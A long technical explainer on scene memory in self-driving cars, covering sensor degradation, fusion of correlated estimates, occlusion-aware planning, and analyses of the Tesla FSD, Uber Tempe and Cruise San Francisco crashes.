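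When a remembered pedestrian is missing from the latest list of detections, either the sensor looked at the right place and found nobody, or it couldn't look. Only the first is a reason to remove the pedestrian from the scene model. Write p for the probability that the pedestrian is there and d for the chance that the sensor would detect them if they were. After an empty reading, and ignoring false detections, the probability becomes:

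p′ = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The table starts from a probability of 95% and assumes that misses are independent.

| Chance of detection if present | After 1 empty reading | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (clear view) | 66% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% (fog) | 90% | 83% | 70% |
| 0% (a van in the way) | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Three readings with no detection should lower the estimated probability that a tracked pedestrian is still there to close to zero if the sensor had a clear view, but they give no evidence either way if its view was blocked. A list of detections alone looks the same in both cases. If the software always assumes a clear view, it drops pedestrians from the world model while they are hidden, which is when the car relies on the model to account for them.

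So a sensor should also report which space it found empty. If a lidar pulse reflects off a wall 30 metres away, the path to the wall was clear. The sonar maps of the 1980s used echoes in much the same way. A pulse that never comes back is ambiguous, because it may have gone into open sky or hit a dark, wet surface that reflected too little light. A camera network can mark visible stretches of road as free, but it infers this from their appearance. The planner needs to treat areas separately if no sensor has confirmed that they are empty.

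### Whether the sensor is working

Mud, condensation or a low sun can stop a good sensor from detecting anything. If its reports don't mention the problem, the scene model treats the missing detections as evidence that the street is empty. With the detection rates in the table's first row and a blinded camera running at 30 frames a second, the model would drop a pedestrian within a tenth of a second. A tracker with a reserved age of 2 seconds keeps the track longer, but still deletes it unless a warning arrives within that time.

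The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating a failure of this kind since October 2024 in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers and brakes under a human driver's supervision. Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), this software missed common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

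On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents. It must complete this stage before it can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*.

Tesla started improving the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

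In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how much longer it takes to warn the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another question concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to the limits of using only cameras.

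False alarms are a difficult problem. Suppose glare or fog seriously degrades the view in 1% of driving, and a detector catches 95% of those moments but also raises an alarm in 5% of the rest. About five out of six alarms would then be false. Raising the detector's threshold would prevent most of these false alarms, but the detector would also miss more real cases. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its counts of correct and false alarms, and for any trade-offs it observed when it reduced unnecessary braking.

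NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a recall or of the investigation closing.

The crashes are good evidence that camera software can fail to detect that its own view is degraded. They don't show how often this happens, because NHTSA has not published how much FSD drives in glare or fog. NHTSA also has not established whether FSD's memory contributed. If FSD lost track of a vehicle that was in its scene model, an early warning from the camera could have led the software to keep it there. This does not apply to vehicles that FSD never detected, since they were never in the model.

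### Whether the sensor has already smoothed its data

Some radars and cameras run their own tracker and send the car's central computer a list of objects. This takes less bandwidth than sending raw detections, and the tracker's smoothing helps a system without memory. But the smoothing causes problems when the central computer runs a second filter on the list.

Suppose a sensor measures the distance to a stationary object with a variance of 1 square metre, and in each cycle reports the average of its last ten measurements. Each report has a variance of 0.1, but consecutive reports share nine of their ten measurements, so their errors are strongly correlated. Ten consecutive reports draw on only 19 measurements, and their average has a variance of 0.067. A filter that combines them as though they were independent will calculate a variance of 0.01. It will therefore put its typical error at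 10 centimetres when it is actually 26, and give too little weight to any other sensor that disagrees.

The two trackers' delays also add up. If each requires six consecutive detections, a new object needs at least 11 frames, instead of six, to enter the scene model. If each has a reserved age of 2 seconds and the sensor keeps sending predicted positions for an object it has lost, the central tracker will count those predictions as sightings. It may then keep a vanished object for 4 seconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 80 metres.

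The cleanest solution is for the sensor to send unsmoothed detections. Otherwise, the central computer can discard all but every tenth report, which in this example makes the errors independent again. In a real tracker, though, old readings lose influence gradually, and the supplier may not disclose how quickly.

In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for combining two estimates when nobody knows how their errors are related. Covariance intersection takes estimates a and b, with variances A and B, and a weight ω between 0 and 1:

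- new variance: 1/P = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B
- new estimate: x = P × (ω × a/A + (1 − ω) × b/B)

When the estimates cover several quantities, A, B and P are covariance matrices and the divisions become matrix inverses. The software usually picks the ω that makes P smallest. The standard rule for independent estimates, 1/P = 1/A + 1/B, counts both pieces of evidence in full. The weights in covariance intersection add up to 1, so it never double-counts evidence that the two estimates share. If A and B don't understate the errors, P won't either, however strongly those errors are correlated.

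Say a radar locates a car well in distance and poorly sideways, while a camera does the reverse:

| Estimate | Typical error in distance | Typical error sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Radar alone | 0.50 m | 2.00 m |
| Camera alone | 2.00 m | 0.50 m |
| Both, treated as independent | 0.49 m | 0.49 m |
| Both, by covariance intersection with ω = 0.5 | 0.69 m | 0.69 m |

Covariance intersection gives a far better overall position estimate than either sensor alone. But if the radar's and camera's errors are independent, it needlessly doubles the variance compared with fusion that assumes independence.

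Covariance intersection loses more precision when the reports repeat a single quantity. For the ten smoothed reports above, it keeps the stated variance at 0.1, however many more arrive. This is safe because the true variance is lower, but it removes the drop in uncertainty that lets memory make up for a noisy sensor. That is a strong reason to require raw detections in a car that relies on repeated readings.

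### What existing interfaces carry

Industry standards already provide for much of this information. ISO 23150 defines what sensors send to the fusion unit, the computer that combines their data into a model of the surroundings. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2023), the standard's second edition, lets sensors report at several levels, from individual detections to finished objects. It added an interface for free space, so a sensor can report where it found nothing. It also added covariances to the description of errors and distinguished more carefully between measured, tracked and predicted values. A fusion unit can trace an object back to the detections that produced it, which would help the unit spot evidence it has already used. Separate interfaces cover sensor performance and sensor health.

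ISO replaced this edition with separate parts in June 2026. The part on supporting information, ISO (2026), lists interfaces for sensor calibration, performance, and health.

The Open Simulation Interface (OSI), maintained by the standards association ASAM, is free to read and gives detailed examples of such fields. It connects sensor models in virtual tests and, according to ASAM, began as an interface compliant with ISO 23150. ASAM's *open_simulation_interface* (2022) defines the measurement time as the moment the sensor took the measurement, not when it processed or sent it, according to a clock that all sensors share. Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::SensorData Struct Reference* includes the sensor's mounting position, the typical error in that position, and the error in the car's estimated location.

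For each object, the Open Simulation Interface (OSI) has one field for how long the sensor has tracked it and another for the probability that it exists. OSI's *Struct DetectedItemHeader* defines that probability as "not based on history", which keeps a sensor from passing on its accumulated confidence as fresh evidence. Sensors can also report that their data are reduced or unavailable, or that they are blind. A separate field gives the cause, and ASAM lists darkness, a reduced field of view, internal faults, interference between radars and the beginning of a blockage.

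Knowing why a sensor's detection is degraded is less useful to a filter than knowing by how much. If the sensor reports only "darkness", the fusion unit can't tell whether the chance of detecting a pedestrian has fallen to 80% or to 20%, and the table of empty readings shows how much that number matters. OSI also makes these fields optional, so a sensor model can comply without filling them in. And a sensor that fails to recognise glare will still report its data as available, in the correct format.

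## How should a car treat places its sensors cannot see?

If a car's sensors report empty space as well as objects, the car can remember places where it found nobody. This becomes useful once a van or a building blocks the view. What the car may assume about a hidden place depends on what it saw there before:

| What the car saw earlier | What it can assume now | How long that holds |
|---|---|---|
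| A road user who is now hidden | Someone is near the predicted position | Until the possible error exceeds the planner's margin, about a second for a pedestrian |
| An empty area that is now hidden | Nobody is there yet | Until somebody could have entered unseen |
| Nothing, because the area was always hidden | Somebody may be there, moving or standing still | Until a sensor gets a view of it |

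Even when a pedestrian's predicted position becomes too uncertain to use, the car still has reason to think the pedestrian is close. This matters most at very short range, as with the person trapped under a Cruise robotaxi in 2023.

*Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (2018) points out that every track starts with a detection. A car that relied on tracks alone would therefore treat every blind corner as empty.

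### Assuming the worst

The cautious method assumes that a road user is waiting at the edge of every hidden area. The software then computes a reachable set, which is every place that road user could reach within a given time. For a pedestrian who walks at up to 1.4 metres a second, the set is a circle with a radius of 1.4 metres after one second and 2.8 metres after two. For a vehicle, it stretches along the lane as far as the assumed top speed allows. If the car's planned path avoids all these sets and always leaves room to stop, the car will not run into a hidden road user who behaves as assumed.

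This method needs only the current view and a map, with no memory, but the car must drive slowly. Suppose the corner of a parked van is 1 metre from the car's path. A person walking out from behind it reaches the path in 0.7 seconds. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can lose only 3.6 metres per second in that time, so to be sure of stopping in time, it must pass this van and every other van on the street at no more than 13 km/h.

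*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) uses the example of a child hidden behind a parked car, and concludes that driving becomes over-defensive and unnatural unless the car can assume more about road users it cannot see. It proposes limiting what the car has to anticipate, for example by treating some speeds as unreasonable for those road users. These limits let the car drive faster, but the safety guarantee no longer covers anyone who exceeds them.

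### Ruling out hidden road users over time

Memory can make the car less cautious without changing those assumptions. Nobody can be in a hidden area unless they were already there or came in from somewhere else that the car could not see. The software can therefore store H, the set of places where a hidden road user might be, and update it in each cycle:

H(t) = reach(H(t−1)) − F(t)

Here reach(H(t−1)) is the old set, expanded by the farthest distance anyone in it could have moved since the last cycle, and F(t) is the space the sensors now report as free. At the start, H contains everything outside the car's view. The two steps correspond to the predict and correct steps of a Bayes filter, except that each place is either possible or ruled out instead of having a probability.

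Suppose a car is about to turn across the pavement into a driveway. A delivery van pulls up just beyond the driveway and hides the next 12 metres of pavement, which were empty when the car last saw them. A wall runs along the back of the pavement, and there is an alley at the far end that the car has never seen into.

Two seconds later, someone walking out of the alley at 1.4 metres a second could have covered 2.8 metres, so the 9.2 metres nearest the driveway must still be empty. A car without memory has to assume that someone may already be at the edge of the driveway. If the car remembers the last two seconds, it can calculate that the closest possible person needs another 6.6 seconds to get there, which is enough time to turn in.

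The result depends heavily on the assumed top speed:

| Fastest assumed speed | Possible distance from the alley after 2 s | Pavement still certain to be empty | Time until none of it is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | 2.8 m | 9.2 m | 8.6 s |
| 3 m/s (jogging) | 6 m | 6 m | 4 s |
| 6 m/s (sprinting or cycling) | 12 m | 0 m | 2 s |

If the van has a sliding door on the pavement side, a passenger could get out and reach the driveway within a couple of seconds, so the software would have to treat the door as another unseen entrance.

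Waiting cannot show that the alley is empty, because someone could be standing still in it, but it can rule out some speeds. If a lorry hides 20 metres of road and the car can see both ends of that stretch, a vehicle that has stayed hidden for two seconds must have averaged less than 10 metres a second. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) credits Neel and Saripalli with using successive observations in this way to put an upper bound on how fast a hidden vehicle could emerge.

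### Planners with and without memory

*Foresee the Unseen* (Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) calls this method sequential reasoning. The method represents possible hidden road users as moving points that fill the hidden space, so it makes no assumption about their shape or which way they face. In simulations of various junctions, it significantly shortened the car's crossing time without reducing safety.

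Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Share the Unseen*, added a roadside sensor that sends its own view to the car by radio. They simulated a left turn at a junction where a building and a passing vehicle both blocked the car's view. They assumed that hidden vehicles might drive at up to 120% of the speed limit but would not reverse. The table shows what the car did with each combination:

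| Planner | Car's own sensors | With the roadside sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | Stopped completely | Stopped completely |
| With memory | Slowed down | Kept its target speed |

The planner without memory kept waiting after the other vehicle had passed, in case another was hidden behind it. The roadside sensor did not help because it could not see that stretch of road either. The planner with memory had ruled out a second vehicle by 2.5 seconds into the test. This test covered only one junction, so it is weak evidence of the typical benefit, but it shows that an extra sensor can be useless to a car that does not store what the sensor showed a moment earlier.

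The researchers also tried the method on the truck maker Scania's test track. A lorry with six lidars had to turn right at a T-junction, while a parked truck sent it its own view ten times a second. When a construction truck hid part of the opposite lane from both vehicles, the software correctly inferred that the hidden part was still empty. The method kept working when several messages were lost or went unprocessed. The track test did not include a planner without memory.

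A car without memory can be too slow or too fast, depending on whether its software assumes that hidden places are occupied or empty. A simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) shows how it can be too fast. As a hidden vehicle approached a junction at 4.2 metres a second, the planner that tracked hidden areas let it pass before driving on, whereas the planner without tracking did not slow down.

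### The cost of a false "free" reading

These studies mostly assume that any space the sensors report as free really is free. Theunisse (2024), in *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, tested the method with imperfect sensors, on small robots that drove at 0.4 metres a second through a model junction. Theunisse measured the smallest gap between two vehicles in which the robot would cross:

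| Planner | Ignoring sensor and control errors | With safety margins for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 3.9 m | 6.7 m |
| With memory | 2.7 m | 4.7 m |

Memory reduced the gap by about 30% in both cases, but the safety margins increased it by more, so a robot with both needed a larger gap than one with neither.

Theunisse also ran six traffic scenes. Memory saved time in all six when the robot ignored errors, but in only three when it added safety margins to allow for them, with savings of up to 2.2 seconds. The margins shrink the area that the robot can count as free, so it often hadn't seen enough beforehand to rule anything out. In another test, a parked vehicle blocked the view near the junction. In the hardest version, the robot with memory crossed in all seven attempts and the robot without memory in none. With safety margins, neither crossed.

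Errors in perceiving free space limited the robot more than errors in following its planned path, so better sensors would make this kind of memory more useful.

Sequential reasoning is also vulnerable to a single bad reading. Very rarely, the lidar missed another robot completely for one scan, and the software ruled out hidden traffic in the area that robot was blocking. The lidar detected the robot again on the next scan, but the software did not put the area back into H, and Theunisse warns that collisions are then likely. Without memory, the software would have computed the hidden area from the next scan alone.

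If a lidar sweeping ten times a second reports occupied space as free once in 100,000 scans, the mistake happens about once every three hours. A planner without memory would be exposed to the error for a tenth of a second, but one with memory could be exposed for as long as the area stays hidden. Sequential reasoning therefore needs a sensor that almost never makes this mistake. Theunisse suggests adding every lidar detection on the road to H, so that later readings can correct the error. The software could also wait for several clear scans before it treats a place as free, but it would then take longer to benefit from what it sees.

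### Places the car has never seen

A record of empty space doesn't help on road the car hasn't seen yet, so the car has to be able to stop within the distance it can see.

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated a car approaching a crest that cuts its view from 50 metres to 15. The car aims for 15 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs at least 22.5 metres to stop. It has to slow to about 11 metres a second to stop within the 15 metres it can see, allowing 0.2 seconds to react.

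They compared three planners, with and without a stationary vehicle just over the crest:

- One that ignored hidden traffic kept its speed and could not stop in time.
- One with an added safety check drove normally for two seconds, then braked hard whether or not there was a vehicle. It could stop just in time. If the road was clear, it accelerated rapidly until the check intervened again.
- One that included the coming loss of view in its plan slowed down early and could also stop in time.

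The last planner avoids emergency braking because it calculates in advance where its view will shrink, using the shape of the road, which a stored map can supply. The test had a single lane and perfect detection of everything in view, so it shows the benefit of planning ahead but not how well the method would work with real sensors.

Hidden road users cause crashes. Nyberg and colleagues list three Waymo collisions from 2023 and 2024 in which a city bus hid a car, a delivery truck hid a cyclist, and an SUV hid a turning vehicle. All the reported injuries were minor. The crash reports don't assign blame or establish whether the Waymo cars could have used earlier observations to avoid the collisions.

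### Learning to anticipate hidden road users

A neural network can learn to anticipate hidden road users without computing reachable sets. *ReasonNet* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that used camera and lidar data to plan a path in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network led CARLA's public ranking in November 2022.

The network's short-term memory held features from the last four stored frames, which would span about 0.8 seconds at the training data's rate of ten frames a second. Its long-term memory kept older features that probably belonged to an object or that the network had used often.

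Shao and colleagues built four types of scene with hidden road users and tested the network on 20 cases of each. The table gives the share of cases that the car completed successfully:

| Scene | No memory | Short-term memory only | Both memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian walks behind parked cars, then steps out | 22% | 32% | 63% |
| Vehicles ahead brake for a pedestrian the car can't see | 28% | 58% | 73% |
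| A truck hides oncoming cars on and off during a left turn | 26% | 40% | 80% |
| Trucks ahead brake for a hidden vehicle running a red light | 25% | 55% | 70% |

Long-term memory made the most difference when the car had seen the road user earlier. When it hadn't, the main clue was other vehicles braking, and a short memory was enough to detect much of that braking.

Memory alone was not enough, however. With both memories kept, removing the part of the network that relates road users to one another and to their surroundings reduced success to 27% to 34%. The complete network still failed in 20% to 37% of cases, so these results are strong evidence that memory helps in such scenes, but they do not support a safety guarantee.

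Several later planners combine memory with explicit models of hidden traffic. Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz (2025), in *From Shadows to Safety*, added sequential reasoning to a planner that places "phantom" road users in hidden areas and assesses the risk they pose. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) predicts where hidden obstacles could be and checks that the vehicle's backup manoeuvre avoids them. Other researchers have generated artificial scenes for training networks because recorded drives contain few hidden road users.

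### Parking without ultrasonic sensors

Parking is a favourable case for memory, because the car moves slowly and kerbs, walls and posts stay where they are. In October 2022, Tesla announced that it was removing ultrasonic sensors from its cars (Electrek, 2022). These sensors measure the distance to nearby objects by timing the echoes of sound pulses. According to Fierce Sensors' *Tesla formally ditches ultrasonics for its vision sensing approach*, the change removed 12 sensors from the bumpers of the Model 3 and Model Y, with the Model S and Model X to follow in 2023.

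Tesla replaced its ultrasonic sensors with an occupancy network, which uses camera images to estimate which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, according to Teslarati's *Tesla replaces ultrasonic sensors with Tesla Vision on Model 3 & Y*. But a camera behind the windscreen can't see the ground just in front of the bumper. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the ground and 1.5 metres behind the front of the car, where the bonnet is 0.8 metres high. The bonnet then hides the first 2 metres of ground ahead. A post 30 centimetres high drops out of view when it is 1.25 metres from the bumper, and from there the car has to rely on memory.

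If the car misjudges its own movement by 2%, the remembered distance to the post is off by only 2.5 centimetres by the time the car reaches it. Any error in the last camera estimate matters more. If that estimate was off by 10%, the post is 12 centimetres nearer or further than the car calculates, and the car gets no new reading to correct it. An ultrasonic sensor would keep measuring the distance as the car approached.

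InsideEVs lists Autopark, Summon, Smart Summon and Park Assist, which warns of objects around a slow-moving car, as limited or inactive in new cars while Tesla moved away from ultrasonic sensors. Tesla promised to restore these functions once they performed as well as they had with the sensors. A camera-based Park Assist arrived in 2023, and Autopark and Smart Summon returned in 2024. Their return shows that a car can offer these functions without ultrasonic sensors, but it doesn't show that the car measures short distances as accurately as it would with them.

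A car's memory of its surroundings is much less useful after it has been parked with its cameras off. A post will still be there the next morning, but the space in front of the bumper may no longer be empty. If the car is 1.8 metres wide, someone walking in from the side can reach the middle of the bumper in about 0.6 seconds, so the car's record of that space as empty becomes unreliable almost as soon as the cameras turn off.

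If a cat settles in front of the bumper overnight, the windscreen camera can't see it in the morning, and the stored scene still shows empty ground. The car should therefore treat the space as one it has never seen. It should not creep forward for a better view, as it might at a blind junction, because it could hit the cat. If the way behind is clear, the car could reverse by 1.25 metres, which in this example brings anything at least 30 centimetres high into view. It could also keep its cameras running while parked and record anything that moves into the blind zone, though this would use some battery power. A sensor in the bumper avoids the problem, and Tesla put a camera there when it redesigned the Model Y in 2025.

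## What happens when the scene model is lost, stale or wrong?

The record of empty ground in front of a parked car's bumper was correct when the car made it but is now out of date. Software can also lose a correct record, or store a wrong one and act on it. Two crashes show these failures in unusual detail because investigators published the software's moment-by-moment records. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car repeatedly discarded its record of a woman crossing the road. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi stored the wrong position for a woman it was about to hit, then dragged her along the road.

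### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car had been approaching at 20 metres a second (45 mph). It had lidar, radar and cameras, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and nothing blocked the view.

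Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. It labelled objects it couldn't identify "other", gave them no goal, and treated them as stationary.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
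| 5.2 s | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

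The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it rarely kept her positions long enough to measure her speed. If the lidar located her to within 20 centimetres, two positions a tenth of a second apart would give her speed with an error of about 2.8 metres a second, twice an ordinary walking pace. With positions a second apart, the error would fall to 0.3 metres a second. When the software predicted, 2.5 seconds before impact, that she would travel along the left lane, it had tracked her as a bicycle for only a tenth of a second. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, it collected a full second of positions but treated her as a stationary "other" object.

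At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right. That plan assumed she would stand still, but she was walking to the right. At 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path, and the software detected an emergency for the first time. It then waited a second before responding, as Uber had designed it to. The car was still travelling at about 17 metres a second when it hit her.

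### What remembered positions would have allowed

If the software had kept every lidar position from 5.2 seconds before impact, it would have had 1.3 seconds of history by 3.9 seconds before impact. With the same 20-centimetre errors, the first and last positions alone would have given her speed to within about 0.2 metres a second. Over the remaining 3.9 seconds, that would produce a position error of 0.85 metres, about a quarter of a lane's width. So the software could have predicted that, if she kept walking, she would be in the car's lane when the car arrived.

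The car was then 74 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. It also limited jerk, the rate at which braking can build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. From 20 metres a second:

- a constant 7 metres per second squared stops the car in 20² / (2 × 7) = 29 metres
- with the jerk limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up, during which the car covers 26 metres and slows to 15.1 metres a second
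- stopping from that speed takes another 16 metres, for a total of 42.

The car would have had 32 metres to spare, or 1.6 seconds of driving. Steady braking at 2.7 metres per second squared would have been enough.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 22 metres remained. Tempe police estimated that the Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would just about have stopped it in time if full braking had begun instantly. Braking instantly at 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed from 17 metres per second to about 8. With the jerk limit, the car would still have hit her at nearly 16. Stronger braking could have made the crash much less severe, but recognising the danger earlier would have left a far larger margin.

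Remembering her positions might not have been enough, however. Uber's software combined an object's history with its assumed goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to follow its lane. That assumption might have outweighed the evidence that she was moving sideways. The software also did not assign a crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

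The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Contributing factors included Uber's poor safety assessment and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. The discarded history helps explain why the software recognised the danger so late, but several other protections should still have worked.

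Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second wait and raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which shortens the 42-metre stopping distance to 32. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time to avoid her. This is decent evidence that the combined changes work in this situation, but Uber tested them all at once, so the simulation can't show how much the retained history contributed.

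### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then drove about 6 metres (20 feet) further with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of its analysis. The robotaxi had tracked the woman accurately for more than 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. The main events, timed back from the robotaxi's own impact, were:

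- 4.8 seconds before, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but the software considered only conflicts with the robotaxi's own path
- 2.9 seconds before, the Nissan hit her at 9.7 metres a second
- about 2 seconds before, the robotaxi's tracking of her became intermittent
- 0.78 seconds before, she landed in its lane, 6.5 metres ahead
- 0.25 seconds before, it sent its first braking and steering commands, because something unidentified occupied the space in front.

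The robotaxi could have braked in time only if it had sent the command by the moment she landed. Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that the software should have reacted to the danger in the next lane. When the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi was travelling at 7.9 metres a second and was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. Braking at 5 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 6 metres, so even with a one-second delay it would have stopped well short of that point.

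Koopman calls this the "vanishing pedestrian" problem. To slow down, the software needed only a record that somebody had just been hit a few metres away and must still be close. It didn't need her exact position, and no tracker could have predicted where she would land.

After the second impact, the collision detection software used the latest track to determine which side of the robotaxi had made contact. By then, the lidars supplying this track could detect only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the track placed her beside the robotaxi instead of in front of it. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. If it had classified the collision as frontal, the robotaxi would have stayed where it was.

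An error in the stored map contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stopped, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge. The robotaxi set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 3.4 metres a second.

New sensor data contradicted the stored position. The woman's lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them without classifying or tracking them. Her leg also made a rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others, so the software diagnosed a fault and stopped the car. Koopman says the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

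Unlike in Tempe, changes in the object's classification did not affect the decision to move, because after a collision Cruise's software treated anything not classified as a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The mistake was to treat an unreliable position as certain. If the software had recorded that the position could be off by a metre or more, it could not have ruled out a frontal impact, and staying put would have been the safer choice.

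Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It said a car with the updated software would have stayed where it was.

Koopman recommends a broader rule that, after a collision, a car should not move until it has established where every pedestrian and cyclist is, including anyone underneath it, and should briefly wait for remote staff to look. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the impact, but the robotaxi had set off after less than 2. Waiting blocks traffic, which San Francisco officials had already criticised Cruise for doing.

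### Six kinds of failure

The crashes involved a discarded history, a lost track and an overconfident position. The table adds three other common failures of a scene model.

| Failure | Mechanism | Warning sign | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded state | Software deletes a valid record, for instance when an object's class changes | A "new" object appears where an old one has just ended | Store class and motion separately | A wrong match gives one object another's history |
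| Lost track | Detections stop, or the object moves too suddenly to match | A track ends although the object could not have left | Remember an area where the object may be | Slower driving |
| Swapped identity | Two tracks exchange detections | An impossible change of speed, or a change of appearance | Compare appearance, or postpone the choice between matches | More computation |
| Ghost object | Software tracks something that isn't there | Lidar pulses pass through its position | Delete it after enough evidence of free space | Real objects may disappear too |
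| Overconfident estimate | The stated error is smaller than the real one | Readings differ from predictions by more than they should | Increase the stated error | Less smoothing of noise |
| Contaminated learned memory | A network stores features from bad frames | Its output disagrees with that of a copy without memory | Give unreliable frames less weight | Real but unusual events may get less weight |

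### Discarded and lost objects

Physical objects don't appear from nowhere, so a new track should start at the edge of the sensors' range or beside something that could have hidden the object. If one starts in the middle of an open road, the software should look for a track that has just ended there. In Tempe, this check would have linked each newly classified object to the one before it.

Storing class and motion separately prevents many of these breaks. The tracker could record a 40% chance that an object is a vehicle, 35% that it is a bicycle and 25% that it is a pedestrian, and update these figures without deleting the object's past positions. The planner could then prepare for several plausible paths. The drawback is that a real change of class can lead to wrong predictions. If a passenger steps out of a parked car and the tracker matches the passenger to the car's track, it will at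 first predict that the passenger will stand still.

Matching rules can also lose an object that changes speed abruptly. Suppose a tracker receives ten frames a second and accepts a detection only within 0.8 metres of the predicted position. A pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres a second moves 12 centimetres between frames. If a car hits that pedestrian and throws them at 9.7 metres a second, they move almost a metre between frames, and the tracker rejects the correct detection. Accepting matches from further away would fix this, but the tracker would then confuse neighbouring pedestrians more often.

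The software can instead replace a lost track with a reachable set, which covers everywhere the road user could be by now, as planners do for hidden road users. The set shrinks as sensors confirm free space. If glare blinds the camera, nothing can confirm free space, so the set keeps growing and the car has to slow down. Slowing down would have been the right response in the Tesla crashes where the software lost track of a vehicle ahead.

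### Swapped identities and ghosts

Suppose two pedestrians pass each other in opposite directions, each walking at 1.4 metres a second, and the tracker swaps their identities. Each track now has a velocity that is wrong by 2.8 metres a second. If both people then walk behind a van, their predicted positions are off by 2.8 metres after one second.

A swap is easier to notice while both people are in view. At 30 frames per second, a velocity change of 2.8 metres per second between two frames implies an acceleration of 84 metres per second squared, more than eight times that of gravity. A tracker can flag such a change as a probable mismatch.

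The tracker can also keep several possible matches until later frames show which is right, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Five people can match five detections in 120 ways, and over three frames there are about 1.7 million combinations. It has to drop the unlikely ones early and will occasionally drop the right one.

Identity switches are common in published tests. Dey, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *RCT-AD*, compared camera-based driving networks on 150 of the 20-second nuScenes drives. The number of switches ranged from 906 for UniAD, an earlier network, to 503 for the larger version of their own network. Even 503 is about one switch every six seconds of driving, though the count includes every road user in the test, and many of them would have had no effect on the car's path.

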